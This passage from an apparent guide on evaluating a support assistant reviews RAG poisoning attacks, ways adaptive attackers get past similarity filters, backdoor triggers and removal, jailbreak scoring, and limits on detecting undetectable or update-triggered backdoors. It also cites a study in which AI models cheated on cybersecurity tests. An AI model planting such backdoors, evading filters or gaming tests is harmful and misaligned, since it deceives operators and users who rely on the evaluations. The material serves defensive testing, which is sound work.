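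The agentic and recursive systems gave almost the same number of wrong answers, 270 and 269, despite their different attack success rates. The recursive system's rate is lower mainly because it answered correctly in many cases where the agentic system hedged.

A customer who reads a hedge, such as that the router's warranty is "one year or ninety days, depending on the source", will probably ask a person, but one who reads only the wrong answer, "ninety days", may throw the router away. The router company should therefore decide before the test whether a hedge counts as a success for the attacker.

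### Other explanations for the gap between designs

The recursive system had far more text to work with than the others. A planted passage was one of ten for the standard system but one of about 2,600 for the recursive system, so the false claim may have been outnumbered. Korn thinks this is not the whole explanation, because the recursive system had the plain passage in its context more often and still resisted it. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since the passage was surrounded by thousands of others.

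The obvious check would be to give the standard system the same text, but about 90% of these collections are too long for GPT-5-mini to read at once. Korn suggests using a model that can read more, or giving the standard system 50 and then 100 passages instead of ten. The recursive system was also slower, with a median answer time of 79.5 seconds, compared with 11.0 for the agentic system and 6.4 for the standard one.

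The debate system was weak before any attack, giving no definite answer to 41.4% of the clean questions. The system's original designers reported much better performance. Korn rebuilt it with a different model and acknowledges that this may have caused the problem, so the results provide little evidence about debate in general.

Korn tested only one model, and the choice of model can matter as much as the design. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same ten retrieved passages, up to five of them planted, without any defence. On one set of questions, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer 30% of the time, and the older Llama-2-13B did so 77% of the time. The router company should therefore run its own test instead of relying on published rates for a similar design.

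Test results also depend on the type of question. In Korn's experiment, questions with very short answers tended to fail in all four systems, while those with longer, multi-part answers failed less often. A test of only dates and telephone numbers could therefore exaggerate the risk to an assistant that mostly explains how to set up a router.

### From five planted passages to one

Earlier experiments placed fewer limits on the attacker. *PoisonedRAG* planted five texts for each question among 2,681,468 clean texts and reached a 97% success rate on Natural Questions. The system retrieved five passages per question, so all of them could be planted. Korn points out that such a test shows whether a model follows its documents when they all agree, but not whether it can weigh a false page against genuine ones.

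With one planted document per question, the same method does much worse. Lu and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions with four small models and their very small collection, and it succeeded 30% to 46% of the time. The planted document was usually the top search result, so the method's weakness was in persuading the models. Lu and colleagues' own documents ranked first only about half as often but succeeded 86% to 91% of the time. The ranking comparison is rough because it counts any planted document, including those for other questions. Even so, a tester who looked only at search rankings would have misjudged which attack was more dangerous.

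CorruptRAG's developers designed it to work with a single planted document. They reported 95% success on Natural Questions for the version Korn used, while Korn measured 83% against the standard system over all questions. Much of the difference arises because the original study counted any reply that contained the target text, even if the reply went on to reject it. When Korn counted every reply that mentioned the target answer, the rate was about 92%.

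RAG Security Bench tests many attacks and defences in the same way. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes its 13 attacks. Some are designed to produce a particular wrong answer, some to stop the system from answering, and some to stop it only when a trigger is present. The benchmark also covers six more advanced RAG systems, including ones that retrieve repeatedly.

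The benchmark covered seven defences, and none of the general approaches solved the problem. Combining methods worked best but only partly reduced the effect of poisoning. In the CorruptRAG results that Korn quotes, paraphrasing lowered the attack's success rate from 88% to 83%. A filter that removes passages a language model predicts poorly had no effect, presumably because the planted text was fluent. InstructRAG, which trains the model to explain which passages are unreliable, cut the rate by 26 percentage points.

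### Attackers who know about the filter

Several newer defences remove suspicious retrieved passages before the model answers. Many look for groups of very similar passages, because an attacker who plants five pages with the same false claim tends to produce similar pages.

Chen and colleagues showed how much such a filter's score depends on the attack used to test it. They compared PoisonedRAG with a new attack in which each planted passage has a different style and supporting argument, and one passage casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer. They planted five passages for each of 100 questions and averaged the results over three models. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained the target answer and not the correct one.

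| Defence | Older attack | Varied passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 29% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2% | 26% |

Without a defence, the two attacks look equally strong. A company that tested either filter with only the older attack would have concluded that it had almost solved the problem. The new attack required no feedback from the filters, only the general knowledge that they check for similarity. When the attackers could also use the retrieval model's internal calculations to adjust their passages, the success rates rose to 36% and 38%.

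An attacker may know more than that. Jiao and colleagues tested their own filter, GuardRAG, against one who did. GuardRAG retrieves twice as many passages as usual, deletes near-duplicates and sorts the rest into groups by the similarity of their embeddings. It then gives each group a suspicion score:

S = r × log(n + 1) / σ

Here r is the group's similarity to the question, n is the number of passages in the group, and σ is their average distance from the group's centre. A large, tightly packed group that closely matches the question gets a high score. GuardRAG ignores groups with fewer than three passages and removes the highest-scoring group among the rest.

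The researchers first split five planted passages into groups of three and two, and GuardRAG still cut the attack's success rate from 76% to 6%. They then simulated an attacker who could see how the filter responded and choose the best five of 15 passages. GuardRAG cut the success rate of this attack from 77% to 23%, but the attack still got past the filter almost four times as often as in the first test.

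The rule about groups of three can also miss a single planted page, like the ones in Korn's experiment, because one page cannot form a suspicious group by itself. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes unreliable when retrieval returns only a few planted passages.

The filter in *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) has nearly the opposite weakness. It has the model answer once with all five retrieved passages, then five more times, leaving out a different passage each time. It then removes the passage whose absence changes the answer most or makes the model most certain. If one page wrongly gives the warranty as ninety days and the assistant repeats it, leaving that page out should restore the correct answer, but if three planted pages agree, leaving out one doesn't change the answer because the other two still contain the error.

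Kumar and colleagues report no successful attacks on the defended system, but their main experiments put at most one planted passage among the five. They describe multiple passages that agree with each other as the method's central known weakness, and they have not yet measured the effect of such passages. No condition had more than 190 questions open to attack, so by the 3/n rule, zero successes can at best put the true success rate below about 1.6%.

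An attacker who knew which of these two filters a company used could choose how many pages to plant to get past it. The company should therefore test any filter with one planted page, several similar ones and several dissimilar ones. It should also have someone who knows how the filter works try to get past it, with a fixed limit on pages and attempts. Xu and colleagues surveyed 135 works on RAG security and found that few defences had been tested against an attacker who knew about them. They recommend that every report state what the attacker knew, how many pages the attacker could plant, and whether the attack adapted to the defence.

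### The honest documents a filter removes

A filter that deleted every retrieved passage would stop every attack, so the test also has to measure what a defence does to genuine documents. Jiao and colleagues ran GuardRAG on collections without any planted passages.

| Retrieved passages | Honest passages removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.4% | 90% |
| With near-identical copies of correct passages | 27.2% | 90% |
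| With paraphrases of correct passages | 35.6% | 72% |

Removing copies did no harm because one copy of each passage remained. Paraphrases were a problem because they differ too much to be removed as duplicates but are similar enough to form a tight group, as coordinated planted pages do.

Company documents contain many such paraphrases. The returns period might appear in the policy, the order confirmation, the help page and a training guide for agents, each time in slightly different words. GuardRAG could remove all four and leave a single planted page in place. Before using such a filter, the company should run its ordinary held-out questions with the filter on and off, and look most closely at subjects that several documents cover.

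Kumar and colleagues' filter needs six answers for every question instead of one, although the company can generate several of them at once. It can also remove the most informative genuine passage, because an assistant's answer should change when the only page with the right information is left out.

### How closely the test resembles a real attack

An attack can be easy when no genuine document competes with the planted page. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the journalist Germain describes using a fake article on a personal website to get both assistants to tell users that Germain could eat more hot dogs than any other technology journalist.

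In the comments on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), a reader posted what the chatbot Grok said about the subject on February 25, 2026. Grok still named Germain as the champion but described the article as deliberately fake. It also said the other assistants had picked up the claim within about 24 hours. If so, they must have found the article by searching the web, since a model's training data doesn't change that quickly. By then, Grok could also find reports about the hoax, not just the false page.

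Korn's test requires a correct passage in the top ten, so it excludes questions that none of the documents answer. The router company should include some of these, such as the burglar alarm question. The tester can plant a page that lists the alarm as compatible and see whether the assistant repeats the claim. The attack may well succeed more often on these questions than on warranty questions, and the company should report the two rates separately.

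Public questions create another difficulty, because the model may have learned the answers in training. GPT-5-mini's training data probably included many of the facts in Natural Questions, and Korn notes that this may have helped it resist some planted passages. Zhao and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in systems that retrieve facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. These systems retrieved at least one planted fact for more than 90% of the questions, but the models did not always use it, apparently because it contradicted what they had already learned.

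A model has no such memory of the router company's warranty terms, so a published success rate may be too low for private documents. The company can check this by asking its test questions with retrieval switched off. Questions the assistant still answers correctly belong in a separate slice.

In other ways, these tests make the attacker's job too easy. Korn's optimised passages repeated each test question exactly, which helps explain why retrieval found them almost every time. A real attacker would have to guess how customers will phrase a question. The company can measure how much this matters by planting a page written for one wording and asking the same question in ten other ways. An attacker might also target every question about a product rather than just one. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 64 papers on attacks covered such broader aims, compared with only 2 of 56 papers on defences.

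These experiments also all assume that the attacker can add a page to the collection. Xu and colleagues counted 42 attack papers that start by changing the stored documents but only four defence papers that act at that stage, for instance by checking where a document came from. The company can test this assumption with a harmless page that contains a unique made-up phrase. It would submit the page through the customer forum, a supplier's manual and an ordinary employee's wiki account, then search the index for the phrase to see which routes worked.

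## Scoring and reporting the results

Suppose the router company retrains its assistant to remove the "blue heron invoice" backdoor. The phrase produced a forbidden refund promise on 95% of test tickets before retraining and on 20% afterwards. The retraining may have helped, but somebody may also have lowered the prompt length limit that week, so that in most tests the software cut out the phrase before the model read it.

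### Whether the trigger reached the model

Chat software rarely passes a user's text to the model unchanged. It wraps each message in a template, drops or summarises old messages, and cuts whatever exceeds the length limit. An experiment published in 2026 measured how often a piece of text survives this processing. Its author put a harmless marker, such as a random string or an ordinary phrase, into conversations and long documents, ran them through typical software settings for four small models, and checked whether the marker was still among the final tokens. Half of the 916,200 trials were controls with no marker, and the check found no marker in any of them.

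| How the software shortened the prompt | Where the marker was | Markers delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the beginning | Start | 21% |
| Cut the beginning | End | 94% |
| Kept only recent messages | Start | 33% |
| Kept only recent messages | Middle | 55% |
| Cut the end | Standing instructions | 97% |

When the software cut off the end of the prompt, it removed almost every marker in tool output, where retrieved documents may also appear. When it left the prompt whole, at least 99% of markers remained.

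If a trigger works 95% of the time but reaches the model in only 21% of tests, the measured attack success rate is 0.21 × 0.95, or 20%. This would fully explain the router company's result even if the retraining had no effect.

The 21% does not predict results for other systems. The experiment limited prompts to between 512 and 2,048 tokens, far fewer than current models can accept, and it tested delivery without running any backdoored models. But a long support conversation with five retrieved passages can still exceed the limit a company has set.

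To check that the trigger reached the model, the software saves the final tokens just before each call. The tester converts them back to text, searches for the trigger, and sets aside any trial in which it is missing. If the input includes a summary, the tester examines it more closely, because a summary can lose the exact phrase but keep its meaning.

The company should run the test twice, once with the live settings and once with shortening switched off. The first run shows whether customers can trigger the backdoor today. The second shows whether the backdoor exists at all, which matters because the length limit may change next month.

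### Exact words and restored answers

When a backdoor produces a fixed sentence, testers often count only replies that contain that exact sentence. This can be misleading, as another 2026 experiment shows. The researcher trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that" to any prompt containing "Current Year: 2024", then tried a published removal method. The method subtracts a pattern associated with the backdoor from the model's internal activity at one layer.

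The method cut the attack success rate on Llama-2 by 95% when measured by exact matching. But at the layer that gave this result, 69.5% of the replies were "Sorry. I can not help with that.", which is still a refusal, in slightly different words.

The author therefore had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort the replies into good, strange, wrong and refused, and calculated a behavioural attack success rate:

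behavioural ASR = 1 − G_after / G_expected

G_after is the share of triggered prompts that get a good answer after the removal, and G_expected is the share that would get one if the trigger had no effect. For Llama-2 at its best layer, these were 30.47% and 65.63%:

1 − 30.47/65.63 = 53.6%

The rate was 100% before the removal, so the method reduced it by 46%, not 95%. For Qwen, the reduction was 28% instead of 75%.

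The two Llama-2 figures come from different layers, and a comparison at the same layer would be worse. Exact-match scores were highest at layer 20, but layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers, so someone who used exact matching to tune the method would have picked the wrong layer. At layer 20, then, only about 3% of replies were good, and the method had restored roughly 5% of the model's normal performance.

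The formula doesn't distinguish a backdoor that survives from a removal method that damages the model, because both reduce the number of good answers. The tester should therefore also report refusals separately and rerun the clean inputs. In the same experiment, a second method that switched off parts of the model made it refuse some harmless requests that didn't contain the trigger.

A careless scoring rule can also exaggerate an attack's success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. One rule counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By that rule, translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic worked 96.0% of the time. When a second model checked whether the reply gave a specific and convincing answer, the rate was 2.7%. For one of the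 three models tested, 31 of the 50 replies that the researchers reviewed only translated the request back into English.

For the refund backdoor, the rule should count a reply as a failure if it commits the company to a refund that its policy does not allow, however the reply is worded.

### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

After trying to remove a backdoor, a company will want to check that the model still works. A multiple-choice benchmark is the easiest way to do this, but it usually measures only which option the model ranks highest, whereas a support reply may be several hundred tokens long and the model can make a mistake at any of them.

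In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering, which means pushing a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. A direction built from general questions, without knowledge of the trigger, worked no better than a random one. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

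Two other studies of steering, neither about backdoors, found similar gaps. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), some steered models never finished their answers, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens. This affected 12 of 288 sets of matched answers, and a two-option test could not have revealed it. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), steering towards refusal had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but none on written ones, while steering towards flattery affected only the written answers. The router company's assistant writes replies, so the company should grade written replies.

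### False activation

A backdoor can also activate without its trigger. The false activation rate is the share of clean inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. Reports should list it separately because clean accuracy, like any average, hardly reflects it.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured false activation on 5,000 ordinary queries and attack success on 1,000 triggered ones. Attack success was above 94% in every configuration. One model's backdoor activated on 1.2% of ordinary queries when the trigger was one word, but on only 0.1% when it was four or five words.

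False activations help a tester who does not know the trigger. If 1.2% of ordinary tickets cause one, testing about 250 would give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. False activations also harm the company, even if no attacker ever uses the trigger phrase. At a rate of 0.1%, 200,000 tickets a month would produce 200 bad replies.

### One success in 32 attempts

An attack success rate can be calculated per answer or per prompt. Hu and colleagues, for example, reported both the share of all answers that contained the attacker's command and the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 answers contained it. The second kind of score is called any-of-k, where k is the number of answers per prompt.

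Neither score can be calculated from the other without knowing how the failures are spread. Suppose 10% of all the assistant's answers to triggered tickets contain a forbidden promise:

| How the failures are spread | Share of answers | Any of 32 | All of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every ticket fails 10% of the time | 10% | 97% | about 0% |
| One ticket in ten always fails | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The last column uses the strictest count. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that an attack's reported success can fall sharply when more repeats have to succeed for it to count as a success, even though the attack is no weaker.

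Researchers sometimes compare scores that they counted differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which one jailbreak scored 89% and its rival 31%, but the first had 392 attempts at each request and the second had one. A request that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B a set of unmodified requests 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in another study had scored 88% on that model, although the two studies used different judges.

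The share of answers that fail measures the risk to a customer who writes once. An attacker who wants a refund can send the same message 32 times and keep the best reply, so the chance that at least one of 32 answers fails (any-of-32) is a better measure of that threat. A report should give both scores and state k, the number of attempts counted in the second.

### Checking the judge

The company cannot read every reply itself, so a second model often acts as the judge. People should first label a sample of the same replies. Two numbers then describe the judge's mistakes:

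precision = correct alarms / all alarms

recall = correct alarms / all real failures

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 answers. People had labelled about 45% of the answers harmful. The last column, calculated from Gao's results, shows the percentage of harmful answers each judge would have reported.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share reported as harmful |
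|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, trained for the task | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The same 596 answers could therefore give an attack success rate of 53% or 3%. The three general models are small, and Gao did not refine their instructions, so a current model would probably do better. Even so, high precision alone does not show that a judge is good.

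Gao also put a refusal sentence in front of harmful answers that each judge had caught. This changed the three general models' verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases, but almost never changed the trained classifier's. The router company should include such replies in its check, because an assistant might well write "I'm afraid I can't approve refunds" and then approve one.

Precision also depends on how common failures are. Suppose a judge catches 95% of forbidden refund promises and wrongly flags 2% of good replies. In an attack test where half the replies contain a promise, 98% of the replies it flags are real failures. On ordinary tickets, where one reply in 1,000 contains a promise, fewer than 5% of the flagged replies are. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) reports a precision of 4.5% for language models that looked for signs of a backdoor, or about 21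 false alarms for every correct one. For rare failures, the best solution is to have a person read everything the judge flags, about 42 of every 2,000 ordinary replies in this example, and a random sample of the rest to look for failures the judge missed.

For common outcomes, a formula can correct the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use

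θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The corrected accuracy is (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1), where p is the share of replies the judge marks correct, q₁ is the share of truly correct replies it marks correct, and q₀ is the share of truly incorrect replies it marks incorrect. If the judge marks 92% of the assistant's replies correct, with q₁ at 96% and q₀ at 70%, the corrected accuracy is 0.62/0.66, or 94%.

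The correction adds uncertainty because q₀ and q₁ are also estimates. With 2,000 replies and human labels for 200 correct and 200 incorrect ones, the margin of error is about 4 points. It would be about 1 point if people graded all 2,000 replies.

A judge checked on one system may also be unreliable on another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge's measured failure rates are 60% for the first system and 46% for the second, because it tends to flag correct responses as failures on the first and miss failures on the second. Anyone who compares two systems should therefore check the judge separately on each.

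*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four established judges against 6,642 human labels on answers from different models and attacks. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The test was hard because it included only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals. But an any-of-k score tends to collect the same kind of difficult answers, since one false alarm is enough to count a harmless ticket as a failure.

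People make mistakes as well. In the experiment on backdoor removal, the author and Gemini disagreed on 24 of 280 replies. After rechecking those replies, the author decided that Gemini had been wrong on 13 and that the author's own first judgment had been wrong on 11.

### A scorecard for the router assistant

The router company's results might look like this. All the numbers are invented, and staff graded the replies by hand.

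| Test | Result | 95% interval | Required | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random tickets | 94% correct | 93% to 95% | At least 92.5% | Pass |
| Worst of 40 slices, 50 tickets each | 62% correct | 49% to 75% | At least 80% | Fail |
| Forbidden refund promises in the 2,000 random tickets | None | Up to 0.15% | At most 0.1% | Undecided |
| 300 candidate triggers, 20 tickets each | None confirmed, but 9 phrases never reached the model | | None confirmed, all delivered | Incomplete |
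| Plain false page, 200 questions | 9% false answers | 5% to 13% | At most 12% | Undecided |
| Optimised false page, 200 questions | 24% false answers | 18% to 30% | At most 12% | Fail |

The tickets for the slices are separate from the 2,000 random ones. In the trigger test, 97% of the messages arrived with their phrase intact. The other 3% were all 20 messages for each of nine phrases, so the company has not tested those nine phrases.

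The report should also give the battery's detection rate on copies of the assistant with planted triggers that are not in the battery. If the battery caught 17 of 20 such copies, the rate is 85%, but with so few copies the 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to 97%.

### The worst of 40 slices

The worst slice consists of tickets about routers supplied by a landlord. The assistant answered 31 of the 50 correctly. The standard error is

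√(0.62 × 0.38 / 50) = 0.069

and 1.96 standard errors are about 13 points, which gives the interval from 49% to 75%.

That interval would be right if the company had chosen this slice in advance. But it picked the lowest-scoring of 40 slices, and that score is probably low partly through bad luck. If the true accuracy of every slice were 94%, the lowest of the 40 would score about 86% on average. A score of 62% is far below that, so the slice is certainly weak, but its true accuracy is probably higher than 62%. For example, if four slices each had a true accuracy of 70%, the lowest of the four would score about 63% on average.

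The company can correct for this by widening the intervals. For a 95% chance that all 40 contain their true accuracies, each must extend about 3.2 standard errors on either side of its score, which makes this one 62% plus or minus 22 points. It would be better to collect 200 new tickets about landlords' routers and report only the score on those. If the assistant gets 136 right, its accuracy is 68%, plus or minus 6 points, and selection hasn't distorted this estimate.

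### How the cost of a failure sets the threshold

The thresholds in the scorecard differ because the failures cost different amounts. Suppose the company is willing to lose up to $30,000 a month to each kind of failure. The highest acceptable rate is then

maximum rate = accepted loss / (number of tickets × cost per failure)

An ordinary wrong answer costs $2 of an agent's time, so getting all 200,000 monthly tickets wrong would cost $400,000. A limit of $30,000 a month therefore allows an error rate of at most 7.5%, which means accuracy has to be at least 92.5%. A forbidden promise costs $150, so the same limit allows a rate of at most 0.1%.

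The company should compare each threshold with the unfavourable end of the interval, not with the result itself. Zero forbidden promises in 2,000 replies is therefore not enough to pass. Another 1,000 replies without a forbidden promise would lower the upper limit to 0.1%.

For the planted pages, the company might assume that 500 customers ask the assistant for a telephone number before somebody removes the page, and that each one who receives the false number loses $500. If no single incident may cost more than $30,000, the assistant can give the false number in at most 12% of its answers. The optimised page's rate is clearly above that limit, but it would take more test questions to show whether the plain page's rate is too.

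This calculation does not work for triggers, because an attacker who has one can use it as often as they like. The company therefore blocks the release if it confirms even one trigger.

Cost is also a poor guide to the worst slice, because a small slice can have a high error rate and still cost little. If landlords' routers account for 1% of tickets, an accuracy of 62% means 760 wrong answers a month, which cost only $1,520, so the slice would easily pass a test based on cost. But the same customers would repeatedly get bad advice, and the company may reasonably decide that accuracy should not fall below 80% for any group. Until it fixes the problem, it can send those tickets to a person.

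### A single number or a profile

Managers often want a single number. If a report must give only one, the worst result is safer than the average, which can hide a bad result behind good ones. But like worst-group accuracy, the worst result is heavily affected by chance and tends to be lower when a team tests more slices.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a single success rate is incomplete, though not wrong, and that reports should also show how success varies across versions of an attack. An average success rate of 30% across ten wordings of a planted page could mean that each wording works 30% of the time, or that three always work and seven never do. In the second case, an attacker who finds one of the three will succeed every time.

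A profile like the scorecard keeps these differences visible and shows the company what to fix. But people can easily quote the 94% and ignore the rest. The company can prevent this by setting every threshold before the test and requiring a pass on every row. The decision is then as simple as with one number, and a better average can't make up for a failure on planted pages.

The scorecard should also state which version of the assistant it describes. In Zhang's experiments, backdoored models showed the attacker's behaviour at most 0.2% of the time before a further stage of training and 40% to 98% of the time after it, although nobody had tampered with that stage. Those test inputs resembled the training data. On less similar inputs, the rate rose only to between 13% and 30%.

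### Keeping test questions secret

A good score doesn't show that a model is capable if the model had access to the answers. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited the records of 22 leading models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. In 37.1% of the passes, the model had cheated, for instance by finding a published solution on the internet. Excluding these passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Stern instructions against cheating reduced it but did not stop it.

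The router assistant can have the same problem without searching the internet. If a tester saves the questions and answers on the company's wiki, the retrieval system may index them. Test tickets can also end up in the next round of fine-tuning, and engineers who study each failure will gradually fit the assistant to the test. Publishing the probe battery is worse, because the supplier of a poisoned adapter could then train the backdoor to ignore all 300 phrases.

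The company can split its test into an open part and a hidden part. It reuses the open part for development and for comparing versions. It keeps the hidden part where neither the assistant nor its developers can read it, uses it only to decide on a release, and then replaces it with new tickets. If the assistant scores 96% on the open part and 91% on equally difficult new tickets, the 91% is the better estimate of how it will do with customers.

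## What testing by inputs and outputs cannot rule out

Suppose the router assistant passes every row of its scorecard, and none of the questions had leaked. The company still knows only how it answered those questions. A backdoored assistant that gave the same answers would get the same scorecard. Several mathematical results show how far this limits black-box testing.

### Two models with the same transcript

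*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically unless the input contains a trigger. A tester receives one of them, without knowing which, and has to estimate how much harm it will do in use. Until a question contains the trigger, the transcript is equally likely to have come from either model. The tester has no basis for giving the two models different estimates, so the estimate must be wrong for at least one of them.

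Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ the share of inputs in use that do, and L the extra harm from a triggered input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected harm per input then differs between the two models by δL. All m random test questions miss the trigger with probability (1 − ε)^m. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the tester uses, the average error for at least one of the models is no less than

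(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

When the transcripts are identical, the tester's estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two true values half the time. Each such estimate is off by at least half the gap between those values, so the average error is at least a quarter of the gap.

Suppose the trigger is the name of a new router, which appears in one in 10,000 test tickets but in a fifth of next month's tickets. If the model's replies are harmful only when the trigger appears, and always harmful then, a test of 1,000 random tickets will misestimate next month's share of harmful replies by an average of at least 4.5 percentage points, or about 9,000 tickets a month.

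### Choosing each question after seeing the last answer

A tester can also adapt, for example by trying "blue heron" after the word "heron" produces an odd reply. Srivastava's second bound covers testers who may ask anything and who choose each question after seeing the earlier answers.

The proof uses a pseudo-random trigger. A formula with secret coefficients assigns every possible input a number between 0 and 1, and an input is a trigger if its number is below ε. The numbers for any m different inputs are independent of one another, so fifty misses give no hint about where to look next. Each new question has the same chance, ε, of being a trigger, however cleverly the tester chooses it. The chance that m questions include a trigger is therefore at most mε, and the average error in the worst case is at least

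(εL/4)(1 − mε)

This bound is much weaker because it contains ε instead of δ. The formula scatters triggers at random over all inputs, so on average they are as rare in use as in the test. With the numbers from the previous example, the guaranteed error is about 4.5 tickets a month instead of 9,000, and it falls to zero at 10,000 questions. The result shows that adapting cannot improve the odds of finding such a trigger, but for a trigger to be rare in tests and common in use, somebody must know how to produce it.

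### Triggers that require a secret key

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build such triggers with digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature, but cannot produce a new one without the secret key.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. Someone with the secret key can then change a few minor digits in an application so that they form a valid signature, and the checker makes the classifier approve the loan.

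Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor can be planted in any classifier if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, though much of modern cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, no efficient tester who sees only inputs and outputs can distinguish the backdoored classifier from the original. An efficient tester who also reads the weights might discover the signature checker, but still cannot find an input on which the two classifiers differ.

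Srivastava proves a similar result from a different assumption. In this proof, a trigger is an input made of two strings, x and π, for which f(π) = x. The function f is one-way, but a secret "trapdoor" lets its holder find a matching π for any x. A random pair of n-bit strings matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, while the holder can make every input the model receives in use a trigger. The proof requires that the tester cannot compute f. Otherwise the tester could pick any π, calculate x and submit the matching pair. Goldwasser and colleagues' result is stronger because their signatures do not need this restriction.

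### What a probe of internal activity could add

A tester with access to the model's internal activity might not need to wait for a harmful answer. Suppose a probe, a small program that reads this activity, gives a signal when an input contains a trigger. Let α₁ be the share of triggered inputs on which it correctly gives a signal, and α₀ the share of other inputs on which it correctly gives none. The quality of the probe is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. According to Srivastava, a tester can estimate the average harm in use to within ε_R, with a probability of failure no greater than η, from

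m ≥ (18/(γ²ε_R²)) ln(12/η)

inputs from real use and the same number of test inputs. The rarity of the trigger does not appear in the formula. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, an estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million of each, and the router company would need more than seven months to receive that many tickets.

The bound also assumes the tester knows α₁, but measuring α₁ requires triggered inputs, which the tester lacks. And a random sample of real inputs is available only after release.

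The proof also contains an error that matters when triggers are rare. Suppose a tenth of inputs contain the trigger, all of those cause harm, and no others do. With the same 90% probe, Srivastava's formulas would converge to an average harm of 1.2%, however much data the tester collected, when the true figure is 10%. The proof therefore does not establish the bound. The method does correctly estimate how often triggers occur, using the same correction that Lee and colleagues apply to a judge's mistakes, which here gives (0.18 − 0.10)/0.8 = 10%.

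### A harmless update that changes the model's behaviour

So far the model has stayed the same after the test, but the router company will retrain its assistant as new tickets arrive. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no black-box test, even with unlimited questions, can certify how a model will behave after its next update.

Two models that give the same output for every input can still respond differently to further training. Suppose a model has two weights and outputs w₂w₁x. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same output for every x as weights of 0.1 and 10, so no input can distinguish the two versions. But training changes each weight by an amount proportional to the other. If the correct output for x = 1 is 0.9, one training step with a step size of 0.1 changes the first version's output from 1 to 0.98 and the second's from 1 to 0.

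Bakman and colleagues replace the matrix product W₂W₁ with (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁), which leaves every output unchanged. They prove that, under mild conditions, someone can choose A so that one training step on given harmless data makes the model produce a chosen forbidden output.

They then trained language models to behave in a similar way. The training rewarded good answers from the current weights and bad answers from the weights the model would have after one training step on 32 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and replies. The three domains were refusing harmful requests, answering trivia questions honestly, and withholding facts the model was supposed to have forgotten about invented authors. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

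| One training step on | Safe answers to AdvBench | Correct trivia answers (TriviaQA) | Score for revealing forgotten facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before the update) | 95% | 55% | 0 |
| The same 32 Alpaca examples | 9% | 6% | 1 |
| Other Alpaca examples | 9% | 8% | 1 |
| Dolly, another instruction set | 22% | 53% | 1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 92% | 55% | 0 |

The original Llama model hardly changed after any of these updates. On AdvBench, a tampered version of Mistral-7B-Instruct went from 95% safe answers to 4% after a training step on the original Alpaca examples.

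Training on mathematics problems mostly failed to set off the bad behaviour, but this depended on the size of the training step. In a Llama model tampered with for steps ten times the main size, one step on GSM8K raised the average harmfulness of AdvBench answers from 1.0 to 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. With steps a tenth of the main size, the tampering did not work. More training on harmless data did not repair the main Llama model, and after 200 steps on Alpaca examples it had not seen before, only 32% of its AdvBench answers were safe.

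Bakman and colleagues built this fragility deliberately and do not claim that it arises in normal training. An attacker who supplies a base model could build it too. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes models that behave well until a user fine-tunes them on ordinary data, and then insert advertisements, become easy to jailbreak or refuse too many requests.

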